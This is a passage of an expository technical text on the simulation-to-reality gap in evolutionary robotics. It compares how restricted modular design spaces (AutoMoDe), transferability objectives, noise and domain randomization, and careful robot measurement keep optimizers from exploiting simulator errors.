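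Penalties can be added to such limits, but they can reduce performance. When Dai and colleagues penalised the crawler for its mass and number of parts, the heavier of two penalties cut the average number of parts from 16.4 to 8.3 and the performance score from 11,048 to 6,825. They also set a cap of 50 newton-metres on joint torque and penalised violations in proportion to their size. The larger of the two weights they tried greatly reduced violations, but neither eliminated them, so in practice the cap worked as a penalty rather than a strict limit.

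GeCode, the system in Feng, Shi and colleagues' *Bridging Body and Brain* (September 2026), uses the objective to guide the search through the design space. Feng and colleagues train a network to place similar bodies close together on a kind of map. The learner earns a bonus for bodies near one of a few reference points, and the program moves those points towards designs that perform well. The bonus makes the search more efficient but is not meant to prevent exploits. They report performance 69% higher on average than earlier methods.

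None of these newer studies directly compares bounded and unbounded bodies. The closest comparison uses two tasks, Glider and Walker, and limits each limb to carrying at most one, two or three others. As the limit loosened, Lu and colleagues scored 11,082, 11,997 and 10,798 on Glider, and 12,062, 12,962 and 11,982 on Walker. Dai and colleagues also found similar final performance under all three limits. On these flat courses, a tight limit on branching did little to reduce performance. But the depth limit stayed in place throughout, so the comparison cannot show which exploits an unlimited body would have made possible.

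Looser limits did hurt a weaker method that Lu and colleagues adapted for comparison. On Glider, it scored 7,354 when each limb could have at most one further limb attached to it, 4,726 when the limit was two and 425 when it was three.

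## Robot swarms built from a fixed set of behaviours

Ha's bounds applied to a robot's body and left the weights of its policy free. Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles instead keeps the bodies of small swarm robots fixed and requires the optimizer to build their policy from behaviours that people wrote beforehand. The group developed this approach, called AutoMoDe (automatic modular design), to narrow the reality gap.

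A robot swarm has no leader. Each robot acts on what it senses nearby, but the designer wants a result from the whole group, such as twenty robots gathering in one spot. Individual rules that produce a given group result are hard to work out, so researchers often have an optimizer search for them in simulation, score the swarm as a whole, and then load the best-scoring program onto every robot.

The Brussels experiments use the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across. It has eight proximity sensors, eight light sensors, three floor sensors that tell black, grey and white apart, and a board that detects other robots up to 70 cm away. Ten times a second, its program reads the sensors and sets the speed of each wheel.

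### Twelve modules or fifty weights

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced Vanilla, the first version of the method. It has twelve hand-written modules. Six are behaviours: explore at random, stop, move towards the light, move away from it, move towards other robots, and move away from them. The other six are conditions: black floor, grey floor, white floor, many neighbours, few neighbours, and a random event that occurs with a fixed probability.

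Vanilla assembles these modules into a *probabilistic finite-state machine*, a diagram in which each state is a behaviour and each arrow is a condition for switching to another state. At every step, the robot carries out the active behaviour and then checks the conditions on the arrows leaving that state. If several conditions hold, it follows one of those arrows at random. The list of modules is fixed, and there are strict limits of four states per machine and four arrows leaving each state.

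The group compared Vanilla with EvoStick, its own standard version of the evolutionary approach. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) describes EvoStick's policy as a neural network that connects 24 sensor inputs directly to the two wheels. Fifty numbers between −5 and 5 define the network. In each generation, EvoStick keeps the best 20 of 100 networks and fills the other 80 places with randomly altered copies of them.

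Vanilla's design space is restricted but still large. If no arrow leads back to the state it leaves, there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to wire a full four-state machine, even before the optimizer tunes any parameters. A review by Francesca and Birattari (2016), *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, describes a much smaller space. Gauci and colleagues gave each robot one sensor that detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. This left 194,481 possible controllers, few enough to test them all in simulation, and the team then ran the best on forty e-pucks.

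### A small machine for foraging

In the foraging mission that Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) used in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, black patches on the floor stand for food and a white patch for the nest. A lamp shines from behind the nest. The objective is the number of round trips that the swarm makes in 180 seconds. A machine with two states is enough:

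1. The robot starts in the exploration state and wanders until its floor sensors read black.
2. The black-floor arrow takes it to the state for moving towards the light, which leads it to the nest.
3. When the floor turns white, the white-floor arrow returns it to exploration, and the next trip begins.

The optimizer also sets the parameters, such as the probability that the black-floor arrow fires at each step while the robot is on black. If this probability is 1, the robot heads home at the first black reading. If it is 0.1, the arrow takes ten steps, or one second, to fire on average, and at its top speed of 12 cm/s the robot might already have left the patch. A third state could make the robot move away from the light after visiting the nest, with a random arrow back to exploration. If that arrow fires with probability 0.02 per step, the robot drives away for five seconds on average and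 covers up to 60 cm.

The active state also serves as a memory, because a robot that is moving towards the light must have visited a food patch. EvoStick's network sets the wheel speeds from the current sensor readings alone, so the robots it controls have no memory and have to forage in some other way.

### The argument from bias and variance

The case for restriction comes from supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to examples and then has to predict new ones. Suppose the correct value at a point x is f(x), and the fitted model predicts g(x). A different sample of examples would have produced a slightly different g. Averaged over all such samples, the squared error on a new, noisy observation is

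(E[g(x)] − f(x))² + Var[g(x)] + σ².

The first term is the square of the *bias*, the error that remains in the average prediction, often because the model is too simple to represent f. The second is the *variance*, which measures how much the prediction changes between samples. The last is noise that no model can predict. A richer model usually has less bias but more variance, because it can also fit chance patterns in its sample.

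In a doctoral thesis, Francesca applies this reasoning to robots and attributes the reality gap to controllers with too much representational power. Such a controller can fit features of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. In a 2017 poster, Ligot, Hasselmann and colleagues explicitly compare simulation to a training set and reality to a test set.

A controller's score in simulation equals its score on real robots plus the simulator's error for that controller. An optimizer that picks the highest simulated score tends to pick a controller with a large positive error. Suppose all the candidates are equally good in reality, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest simulated score among 100 candidates then exceeds that controller's real score by about 2.5s on average, and the highest among 200,000 by about 4.5s.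 Cutting the candidates from 200,000 to 100 removes less than half of this excess, whereas dividing s by ten removes nine-tenths of it. Restricting the design space could therefore help more by excluding controllers with large simulator errors than by reducing the number of candidates. This would explain how a space with 10¹⁷ machines can be safer than a network with fifty weights.

The analogy holds in that both kinds of optimizer get an inflated score on the material they were fitted to. It is weaker when it comes to reducing variance. Training and test examples normally come from the same source, so a larger sample reduces variance, but running a simulator more often only averages out its random noise and repeats errors such as a wrong friction value. Variance is the spread across samples, so measuring it here would require designing controllers in many simulators and comparing them. The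 swarm studies used one simulator and infer variance from the drop in score on real robots.

Some work with a second simulator supports the analogy. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) recall their earlier finding that controllers designed in one simulator can perform worse in another, much as they do in reality. The second simulator was no more realistic than the first, so performance can drop even when the original environment is not a simplified version of the new one. However, they had chosen the second simulator by hand to reproduce a drop they had already seen.

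### Experts with and without the modules

The early tests used two missions, aggregation and foraging. EvoStick did better in simulation, but Vanilla did better on the robots. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020) calls this reversal a rank inversion. The two methods also used different optimizers, so Francesca's team tried training EvoStick's network with Vanilla's optimizer. The network trained this way never beat EvoStick, so the optimizer is unlikely to explain Vanilla's lead.

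In *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) then brought in five human experts, doctoral researchers with about two years' experience of swarm robotics. Each expert invented a mission, wrote a controller for a second mission however they liked, and built a controller for a third from Vanilla's modules, under the same four-state limit. The experts had four hours per controller and could test it only in simulation. Vanilla and EvoStick each had 200,000 simulation runs per mission, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster of 400 processor cores. Every controller then ran ten times on a swarm of 20 e-pucks.

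Across the five missions, the experts restricted to the modules did best, followed by Vanilla. EvoStick and the unrestricted experts did significantly worse than both. The researchers had expected the modules to stifle the experts' creativity, so the restricted experts' success surprised them. The unrestricted controllers had scored well in simulation, but their performance dropped more than the others' on the real robots.

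EvoStick's worst result came on a mission in which robots had to cover a white square and line the edge of a black circle. In four of its ten runs, at least one of the two places had no robots. On another mission, robots had to spread out over the arena while avoiding forbidden patches. The four methods' scores, measured as distances, were within a few centimetres of each other.

The comparison of human experts suggests that the restriction helped, but the protocol allows other explanations. Every expert worked without restrictions on the first day and with the modules on the second, so practice could account for part of the improvement. Each mission had only one unrestricted expert and one restricted expert, and all five experts came from the same laboratory. Experts also started with working, tested code when restricted to the modules, but with an empty program when unrestricted.

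### A stronger optimizer in the same space

The experts had beaten Vanilla using the same modules, so the design space contained better machines that Vanilla's optimizer had missed. That optimizer, F-Race, draws a set of machines at random and tests them on one starting situation after another. It drops any machine that does significantly worse than another and stops when one remains or the simulation budget runs out.

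In 2015 the group replaced F-Race with Iterated F-Race, changing nothing else, and called the new version Chocolate. Iterated F-Race holds a series of such contests, and after each one it draws new machines that resemble the survivors. In new robot runs on the same five missions, Chocolate did significantly better overall than both Vanilla and the restricted experts.

This bears on whether a remedy still works as the optimizer grows stronger. In the lens competition, the heavier of two algorithms found the 23-metre exploit that the lighter one had missed. Here the stronger optimizer found machines that also performed better on real robots. However, the gap between simulation and reality did not shrink on every mission. Vanilla's performance dropped less than Chocolate's when the robots had to gather on a black patch, but more on the shelter mission.

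### Nine network methods on real robots

EvoStick may have been too basic to represent evolved networks, so Hasselmann and colleagues compared nine network methods with Chocolate. Two used CMA-ES, which draws weights from a normal distribution, as Ha's search did, but also learns how the weights vary together. Two used xNES, a closely related method. Four used NEAT, which evolves the wiring of the network along with its weights, and the ninth was EvoStick. They also included a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

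The missions had these objectives:

| Mission | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 180 s | Robots on the more crowded of two black areas, summed over time |
| Homing | 120 s | Robots on the black area at the end |
| Foraging | 180 s | Round trips between food and nest |
| Shelter | 180 s | Robots inside a three-walled shelter, summed over time |
| Directional gate | 120 s | Passages through a gate in the right direction minus those in the wrong one |

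Each method designed ten controllers for each mission, with 200,000 simulation runs per design. All the methods used the same simulator, with the standard precautions against the reality gap: random noise in the simulator's models and random starting positions. Nobody adjusted a method for a particular mission or edited a controller before loading it onto the 20 robots.

In simulation, all nine network methods did significantly better than the random walk, and generally about as well as Chocolate or sometimes better. On real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate. Hasselmann and colleagues rescaled each mission's scores so that 0 was the worst result on real robots and 1 was the best, and the simulated scores were often above 1. Chocolate's scores also fell between simulation and real robots, but by less. The random walk scored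 about the same in both.

CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in simulation, and the small differences between the methods disappeared on the robots. Better search methods therefore did not improve results in the unrestricted space, although Chocolate had improved on Vanilla by searching the restricted space better.

Ligot and Birattari put numbers on the drop using 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies. They measured the error of a simulated score as

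((simulated score − real score) / real score)².

The median error was almost 26 for evolved networks and 0.1 for modular controllers. These errors are squared, so the typical network's simulated score was about six times its real one, while the typical modular controller's was off by about a third. The simulator also correctly predicted which of two controllers would do better in only 47% of 43,520 pairs, slightly worse than chance.

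### Loops and walls

The videos from 2021 suggest that the networks were exploiting differences between how simulated and real robots moved. Simulated robots slid along the walls and past one another, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate friction in the simulator. The simulated robots also drove in neat circles, especially in the foraging and gate missions, while some real robots drove in squashed, irregular ones.

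A robot without memory can forage by driving in a circle that passes through both the food and the nest, which scores a round trip on every loop. But small motor errors change the size of the circle a lot. If a robot's wheels are 5 cm apart, a circle with a radius of 50 cm requires one wheel to turn 10% faster than the other. If a motor is off by 5%, that difference becomes 5% or 15%, and the radius becomes 1 metre or 33 cm. A fixed difference between the motors affects the whole loop, whereas random noise at each step largely averages out. A robot that steers towards a lamp is less affected by such errors because it keeps correcting its course.

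One could repair the simulator by modelling friction better and giving each robot slightly different motors. Hasselmann and colleagues favour more accurate simulators in general, but warn that corrections based on the failures of particular controllers may not help with another method or mission. They add that people must watch real robots fail to make such corrections, so the method would no longer be fully automatic. Other researchers have added to the objective an estimate of how well a controller will transfer to real robots.

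### Restriction or human knowledge

Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that Chocolate crossed the reality gap because its design space is relatively small. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because Chocolate's design space differs from that of the networks in several ways, not only in size.

The most important difference may be obstacle avoidance. People who knew the robot wrote it into every behaviour in the modules except stopping. The networks had to evolve it in a simulator where robots slid along walls and had less need of it, and the real robots they controlled then got stuck against walls. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes modules as a way to build in this kind of knowledge, and Hasselmann's own thesis says that creating them takes human expertise.

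The controllers also differ in memory. A state machine stores its current state, but EvoStick and most of the other networks have no memory. Only two of the four NEAT versions could evolve the feedback connections that provide it. Chocolate's space is therefore not a subset of the networks' space, so the comparison does not test the effect of a hard limit alone.

The networks also varied in size, from 50 weights in the single-layer ones to about 350 in those with a hidden layer. If representational power alone caused the drop, the larger networks should have done worse on the robots than the smaller ones, but Hasselmann and colleagues found no such pattern. This is weak evidence, because both kinds already performed close to the random walk and had little room to do worse.

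Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues kept the twelve modules but replaced the state machine with a behaviour tree, a branching structure common in video games. The new method, Maple, also transferred from simulation to real robots better than EvoStick. This suggests that the modules matter more than the structure connecting them, but it does not show how much of the advantage comes from the knowledge built into the modules and how much from the restriction they impose.

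A cleaner test would use modules that no person had designed. *Designing robot swarms (2024)* cites a method by Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari that draws its modules from a repertoire found by novelty search, which rewards behaviours for being unlike earlier ones. Another test would restrict the networks without giving them hand-written skills. Hasselmann and colleagues recommend trying this through regularization, which discourages overfitting, and mention preliminary results from stopping the evolution early.

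Evolved networks have also worked on real robots in other laboratories. Francesca and Birattari's review describes four physically connected robots whose evolved controller worked in reality without adjustment, even on rough ground. It also covers ten aquatic robots that Duarte, Christensen and colleagues tested on a 330 by 190 metre stretch of water in Lisbon. They evolved controllers for homing, dispersing, clustering and monitoring an area, then ran them one after another, and the controllers transferred well to the real swarm. These cases are less of a challenge to the 2021 result, which concerned methods that nobody adapts to the mission, whereas in Lisbon people had divided the mission into parts.

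The Brussels group developed Chocolate, set up the networks it was compared with and chose the 2021 missions. Most of those missions depend on floor colours and a lamp, which the modules can already detect. An independent team might have tuned the networks differently. The 2014 experiment is the group's strongest evidence on this point, because the experts who set its missions did not know what modules were available.

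### Missions that needed more modules

One of those 2014 missions exposed a weakness in the modules. The robots had to spread out over as large an area as possible while staying within 25 cm of one another. EvoStick did better than Vanilla, which lost much of its simulated performance on the robots. Chocolate later matched the restricted experts, but it also showed a clear gap between simulation and reality. Francesca and colleagues blame the board that measures the distance to neighbours, whose readings change with battery level and lighting. Restricting how a program can use a sensor does not help if the simulator models the sensor inaccurately.

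The modules could make robots approach or avoid each other, but they had no behaviour for holding a set distance. Mendiburu (2019) developed two design methods to add this, one modular and one not, and reported significantly better performance than earlier methods. In *AutoMoDe-Mate*, Mendiburu, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2022) then added a module that lets robots form patterns, and showed on physical robots that it worked for coverage and network missions.

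Maple was too restricted in a different way. It found satisfactory controllers with fewer simulation runs than Chocolate, but in one of its two missions it could not produce solutions as complex as Chocolate's. Both methods used the same modules, so the limitation came from Maple's rules for combining them. The team tried several other tree structures, but none performed better than the original on both missions.

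New hardware also requires new modules, since the original twelve cannot use a sensor they were not written for. Pistacchio, the method in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots (2024)*, has modules for displaying colours and for following or avoiding them, which it uses to make some robots herd others. Habanero, from *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, adds modules for laying and detecting artificial pheromone trails, which the robots draw with ultraviolet light on a coated floor. An evolved network would also need new inputs and outputs, but nobody would have to write the behaviours that use them.

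The effort of writing modules is easier to justify if they work on more than one robot. *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, by Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues, looks beyond the reality gap to moving design methods and finished controllers between different robots. Researchers have also extended the approach from software to hardware. *From Network Sensors to Intelligent Systems*, a 2025 review, describes a version called Waffle that designs swarms under financial constraints, which further limit the design space.

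### Learning the objective from demonstrations

All these methods still need someone to write the objective, and restricting the design space does not correct a bad objective. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) kept Chocolate's modules but replaced the hand-written objective with one learned from examples. For each mission, a person supplied five examples of where the 20 robots should end up. The method, Demo-Cho, then had to infer what the examples had in common.

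Demo-Cho describes an arrangement by the distance from each robot to certain landmarks, which are the coloured regions and the robot's nearest neighbour. It converts a distance x into the number 10^(−2x/d), where d is the diameter of the arena. This number is 1 at the landmark, 0.1 at a distance of half the diameter and 0.01 at the full diameter. Because the robots are interchangeable, Demo-Cho sorts the 20 numbers for each landmark from largest to smallest, then joins the sorted numbers into a list φ. The learned objective is a weighted sum of the entries in this list, w·φ.

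The search for the weights w alternates between two steps. The program first chooses weights that score the demonstrated arrangements higher than those its earlier controllers produced. Chocolate then designs a new controller to maximize that score, and the program adds the new controller's arrangements to the comparison. This technique, apprenticeship learning, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Demo-Cho ran for 50 rounds of 10,000 simulations each, 50 times as many simulations as the comparison methods were allowed.

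Gharbi and colleagues tested Demo-Cho on four missions and graded the results with the original hand-written objectives, which it had never received. In simulation it did about as well as Chocolate and EvoStick, which had optimized those objectives directly. All three performed worse on the physical robots, where Demo-Cho and Chocolate remained similar on every mission and both beat EvoStick on one. Learning the objective apparently did not change the reality gap, as one would expect if it addresses a different fault from restricting the design space. The team did not test a learned objective with an unrestricted network, so the experiment does not measure how much the modules protected against errors in the learned objective.

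Some of the weights do look like such errors. In one mission the swarm had to cover the arena while staying off three black patches, and robots standing on a patch did not count towards coverage. A person writing the objective would probably penalize closeness to the patches. Demo-Cho instead gave its highest weights to having one robot close to each patch, and slightly penalized the fifth to eighth closest. This spreads the swarm out because the patches are in different parts of the arena. The controllers performed satisfactorily, apart from two outliers. But the reward for the closest robot is greatest at zero distance, so a stronger optimizer could raise the learned score by placing a robot on each patch.

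## Robots scored on how well they transfer from simulation

The Brussels group dealt with the reality gap by limiting what its robots could do. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, in Paris, kept the full design space and gave the optimizer a second objective, an estimate of how closely the simulator would match the real robot for each design. Their *transferability approach* is the strongest case in robotics for refining the objective, because nobody has to know in advance which designs the simulator models inaccurately, or why.

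### A wide gap in a small design space

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, explain the approach with a four-legged robot that has eight motors. At time t, each motor turns to the angle

α(t) = (5π/12) · (d·p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ)).

The optimizer chooses only p₁ and p₂, two numbers between 0 and 1 that all eight motors share. The first sets the angle around which a motor swings, and the second sets the size of the swing. The constants d and φ differ between motors and coordinate the legs. No motor can turn more than 75 degrees either way. The objective is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

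The team first optimized the gait in simulation alone. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 mm, so some gaits must have transferred fairly well and others hardly at all. The gait has only two parameters, compared with fifty weights in EvoStick's networks, but it still lost two-thirds of its distance on the robot, which shows that a small design space is little help if the simulator is badly wrong about the designs left in it.

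Mouret and colleagues blame the poor transfer on the simulator modelling slipping feet badly and on unstable gaits magnifying its small errors. Both are familiar problems in simulating legged robots.

With only two numbers to vary, the team could map the whole design space. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and had only one important peak. The maps agreed on part of one peak, where gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was good enough to find a working gait, provided the search stayed in that region.

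### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Mapping the space by brute force defeats the purpose of a simulator, so the transferability approach learns the trustworthy region from a few trials. For each gait tried on the robot, the program compares the real path of the robot's body with the simulated path and adds up the squared distances between them. This sum is the *disagreement*. The search then runs as follows:

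1. Simulate all 40 gaits in the population. Record the distance each one covers, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
2. Estimate each gait's disagreement from the trials already made on the robot, giving more weight to trials of gaits with similar distance, height and heading.
3. Breed the next generation from gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a low estimated disagreement.
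4. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the real robot, and add the result to the data for step 2.
5. After 200 generations, choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those that pass a cutoff for estimated transferability.

The whole search takes about 8,000 simulated runs and about ten physical trials.

The estimate in step 2 is a weighted average. If the trials so far measured disagreements D₁ to Dₙ, the estimate for a new gait is

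(D₁/s₁² + … + Dₙ/sₙ²) / (1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ²),

where s₁ is the difference between the new gait and the first one tried, and so on. (The team used this method, called inverse distance weighting, because it is simple. The exponent 2 is the usual choice.)

In step 3, one gait beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The algorithm favours gaits that no other gait beats, so nobody has to decide how many millimetres offset a given amount of disagreement. Ventrella had to tune weights of that kind by hand. Step 5 reintroduces this decision as a cutoff, which resembles a hard limit but applies to an estimate and only at the end, so a gait that transfers badly can still survive and breed during the search.

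Mouret and colleagues argue that using the ten trials to predict the real distance directly would amount to learning a new simulator, including the laws of mechanics, from a handful of examples. Recognizing an untrustworthy simulation can be much easier. In many simulators, for instance, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple threshold on height is enough to flag those simulations.

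### Results on the quadruped

The team ran each method at least ten times and measured how far the real robot traveled with each final gait. With gaits from the transferability approach, the robot covered nearly the same distance as in the simulator and went significantly further than with gaits from any other method.

The comparison included three other ways to use physical trials. One evolved gaits directly on the robot, with a population of four and 20 trials. Another took the best simulated gait and adjusted it in ten steps on the robot, which improved it significantly but left it far worse than the gaits scored on transfer. The third used the trials to predict how far a gait would carry the real robot. This beat simulation alone but was not significantly better than evolving on the robot.

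The new objective excluded some good designs. Both maps contained gaits that covered about 1,500 mm, but the search found neither the simulated optimum nor the real one. The objective also penalizes gaits that do better in reality than in simulation, because it counts disagreement in either direction.

The team acknowledges that this was an easy problem, with two numbers to set and many good solutions. They obtained similar results with a wheeled robot in a maze. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the approach to a small humanoid in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) builds on the same approach to evolve a collection of walking behaviours.

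### Randomizing what the simulator cannot model

An older remedy from the University of Sussex changes the evaluator instead. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, in simulators with three levels of random noise. They scored each controller out of ten on how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched its behaviour in simulation. Each reported score is the average of five runs.

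| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and the groups are small, but individual controllers show what went wrong. In a simulation without noise, one controller circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and because the controller was blind on one side, the robot eventually hit things.

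Doubling the noise in the simulator produced a new exploit. One light-seeking controller used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were too dimly lit to drive it forward, but the extra noise in the simulator occasionally raised both readings enough to move it. With less noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

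*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) concluded that the simulator has to vary between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that is present in every trial. The designer first lists the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs, and models them roughly. The designer then varies everything else in the simulator so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on it will sometimes fail. Finally, the designer varies the listed interactions a little, to cover errors in the rough model. Since the score averages several trials, it favours controllers that do well in all of them.

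One test used a T-shaped maze in which a Khepera had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at the junction. The simulator used two separate corridors with no junction. It moved the virtual robot down the first, then turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable, so that they were sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. The corridor width varied between 13 and 23 cm.

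Evolution took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken 17 months on a real robot. The controller then succeeded in all 60 trials on a real robot, including 20 in an 11 cm corridor, narrower than any in the simulator. In a second test, a robot with a camera had to steer towards a triangle rather than a square under disco lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials.

Repairs to Sims's simulator made its physics more accurate. Randomization leaves every version of the simulator inaccurate but keeps the optimizer from exploiting the inaccuracies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, similarly separates methods that reduce the gap between simulation and reality from methods that accept the gap and try to overcome it.

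Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general rule for what to randomize or by how much, and that legged robots are an especially hard case. Jakobi did evolve a walking controller for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors, but without this randomization. Clashing legs and a dragging belly are very hard to simulate, and a robot that walks well has neither. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi therefore modelled only good walking and wrote an objective that rewarded speed and subtracted small penalties for instability and for letting the body touch the ground. High-scoring controllers produced behaviour that the simulator modelled roughly correctly. Mouret and colleagues pursued the same goal, but their program learned from trials which behaviours the simulator modelled well, while Jakobi had worked this out by reasoning about legs.

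Jakobi reports that the robot walked satisfactorily but had no sensors on its legs to record how it walked. The penalties may also have mattered less than the design suggests. At one stage, a bug applied the instability penalty more or less at random, and controllers from those runs still worked on the robot.

Roboticists now call this variation *domain randomization*. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) traces its spread to work on navigation by Sadeghi and Levine in 2017 and a study of robot manipulation. Its purpose is much the same as it was for Jakobi. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes varying friction, terrain, joint friction, masses and delays for a two-legged robot, partly so that the policy cannot exploit artifacts of the simulator.

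### Three gaits

Suppose a designer has to choose between three gaits for a small robot. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column gives each gait's average speed across three simulated floors, from hard to soft.

| Gait | Peak joint speed | Simulated speed | Real speed | Average on three floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 6 rad/s | 13 cm/s | 4 cm/s | 5.7 cm/s (13, 3, 1) |
| Trot | 4 rad/s | 11 cm/s | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s (11, 10, 9) |
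| Crawl | 2 rad/s | 6 cm/s | 6 cm/s | 6 cm/s (6, 6, 6) |

An optimizer that sees only the simulated speed picks the bound, which is the slowest gait in reality.

The transferability approach also considers the difference between simulated and real speed, which is 9 cm/s for the bound, 1 cm/s for the trot and 0 cm/s for the crawl. No gait beats another on both objectives, so the search keeps all three, and the final choice depends on how large a difference the designer accepts. The designer would choose the trot with a cutoff of 2 cm/s, but only the crawl meets a cutoff of 0.5 cm/s.

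Randomizing the simulated floor also selects the trot and needs no physical trials, but the designer has to suspect that the floor is modeled inaccurately. Varying the robot's weight instead might leave the bounding gait ranked first.

A hard limit on joint speed selects the trot if the limit is between 4 and 6 rad/s. A limit of 3 rad/s selects the crawl, and a limit of 7 rad/s selects the bounding gait. The limit takes the least work of the three remedies, since it needs neither trials nor extra simulation. But it works only because the bounding gait happens to need the highest joint speed. If the trot needed 6 rad/s and the bounding gait 4, every limit that excluded the bounding gait would also exclude the trot. The same problem arose with height in Krcah's jumpers.

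On the Paris quadruped, all the motors swing at the same rate, so p₂ sets how fast the joints move. A limit on joint speed would cap p₂, cutting the map along a straight line. The limit would have helped only if the simulator's worst errors were in the part of the map it excluded.

### Errors in the estimate

The learned estimate is another proxy, and the optimizer can exploit it. Suppose the robot has tried the trot and the bound, with disagreements of 1 and 9. A new hopping gait differs from the trot by 1 and from the bound by 3. Its estimated disagreement is (1/1 + 9/9) / (1/1 + 1/9) = 1.8, which passes a cutoff of 2. The search may well return this gait even if its true disagreement is 9.

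A weighted average also cannot exceed its largest input. If every early trial happens to go well, the estimate will be low everywhere, even for gaits unlike any the robot has tried.

Running trials during the search reduces this risk. Mouret and colleagues considered running them all beforehand, but preferred to spread them out because the population moves towards high-scoring gaits, where the estimate matters most. However, the program picks the most unusual gait for each trial, so an exploit that resembles the rest of the population could escape testing. An extra trial of the final gait would catch it. Ten trials were enough for a controller with two parameters, but a policy with thousands of weights can go wrong in many more ways. Describing each gait by three features of its simulated behaviour keeps the estimate simple, but may treat two gaits as alike when they differ in something that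 matters on the real floor.

### Too much variation

Randomization needs no physical trials, but it can favor overly cautious gaits. In the example with three gaits, suppose a fraction q of the simulated floors is almost frictionless. The bound and the trot fall over on these floors and score nothing, while the crawl still moves at 6 cm/s. The trot's average drops to 10(1 − q) cm/s, so the crawl wins once q exceeds 0.4. The robot then moves 4 cm/s slower on the real floor than it would with the trot, even though the real floor is never that slippery.

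Recent work describes the same drawback. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely varied conditions may act conservatively even on a robot that matches the simulator's standard settings. *FADA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, says broad randomization often has this effect. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to averaging performance over many environments, and adds that randomization often needs substantial computing power.

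Too much variation can also stop the search from finding a solution. Jakobi tried to evolve the triangle-seeker with a type of network that had earlier learned the task on the real machine, but run after run failed in the randomized simulator, and he had to switch to a different type.

Randomization does not always worsen performance in simulation. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compared policies trained with and without randomization and found that they performed about equally well in simulation. If anything, those trained without it were slightly slower. The study varied fewer quantities than an earlier one, but over wider ranges. Randomizing the motors' gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

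Choosing what to vary still takes judgement, and physical trials often guide it. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained a humanoid to move like people and found on the first hardware runs that the robot's ankles were too stiff. To correct this, rough terrain was added to the simulator, but only after the midpoint of the first training phase, because rough ground from the start could have spoiled the style of movement.

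### Measuring the robot instead

Randomization protects a robot only if real conditions fall within the range it trained on, an assumption that *Learning When to Stop* (2026) sets out. A designer who measures the robot carefully can make that range much narrower.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, went furthest in this direction. They measured a small set of parameters on single motors, on whole robots moving their legs in the air, and on robots walking. They also included the motors' energy losses in the objective, which had only four terms. Their policies transferred to three main robots and ten others without randomizing the robots' dynamics in training. On the four-legged ANYmal, they cut the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance by 32% compared with the best earlier methods. Because they changed both the objective and the simulator,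 this figure does not show how much energy randomization wastes.

Motor models seem to be a common weak point. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), researchers trained a four-legged robot in 4,096 simulated environments at once, varying foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 as well as the body's mass and starting position. This variation did not make up for a poor model of the motors, and transfer remained difficult until the researchers recorded the real joints in motion and trained a small network to predict the motors' torque.

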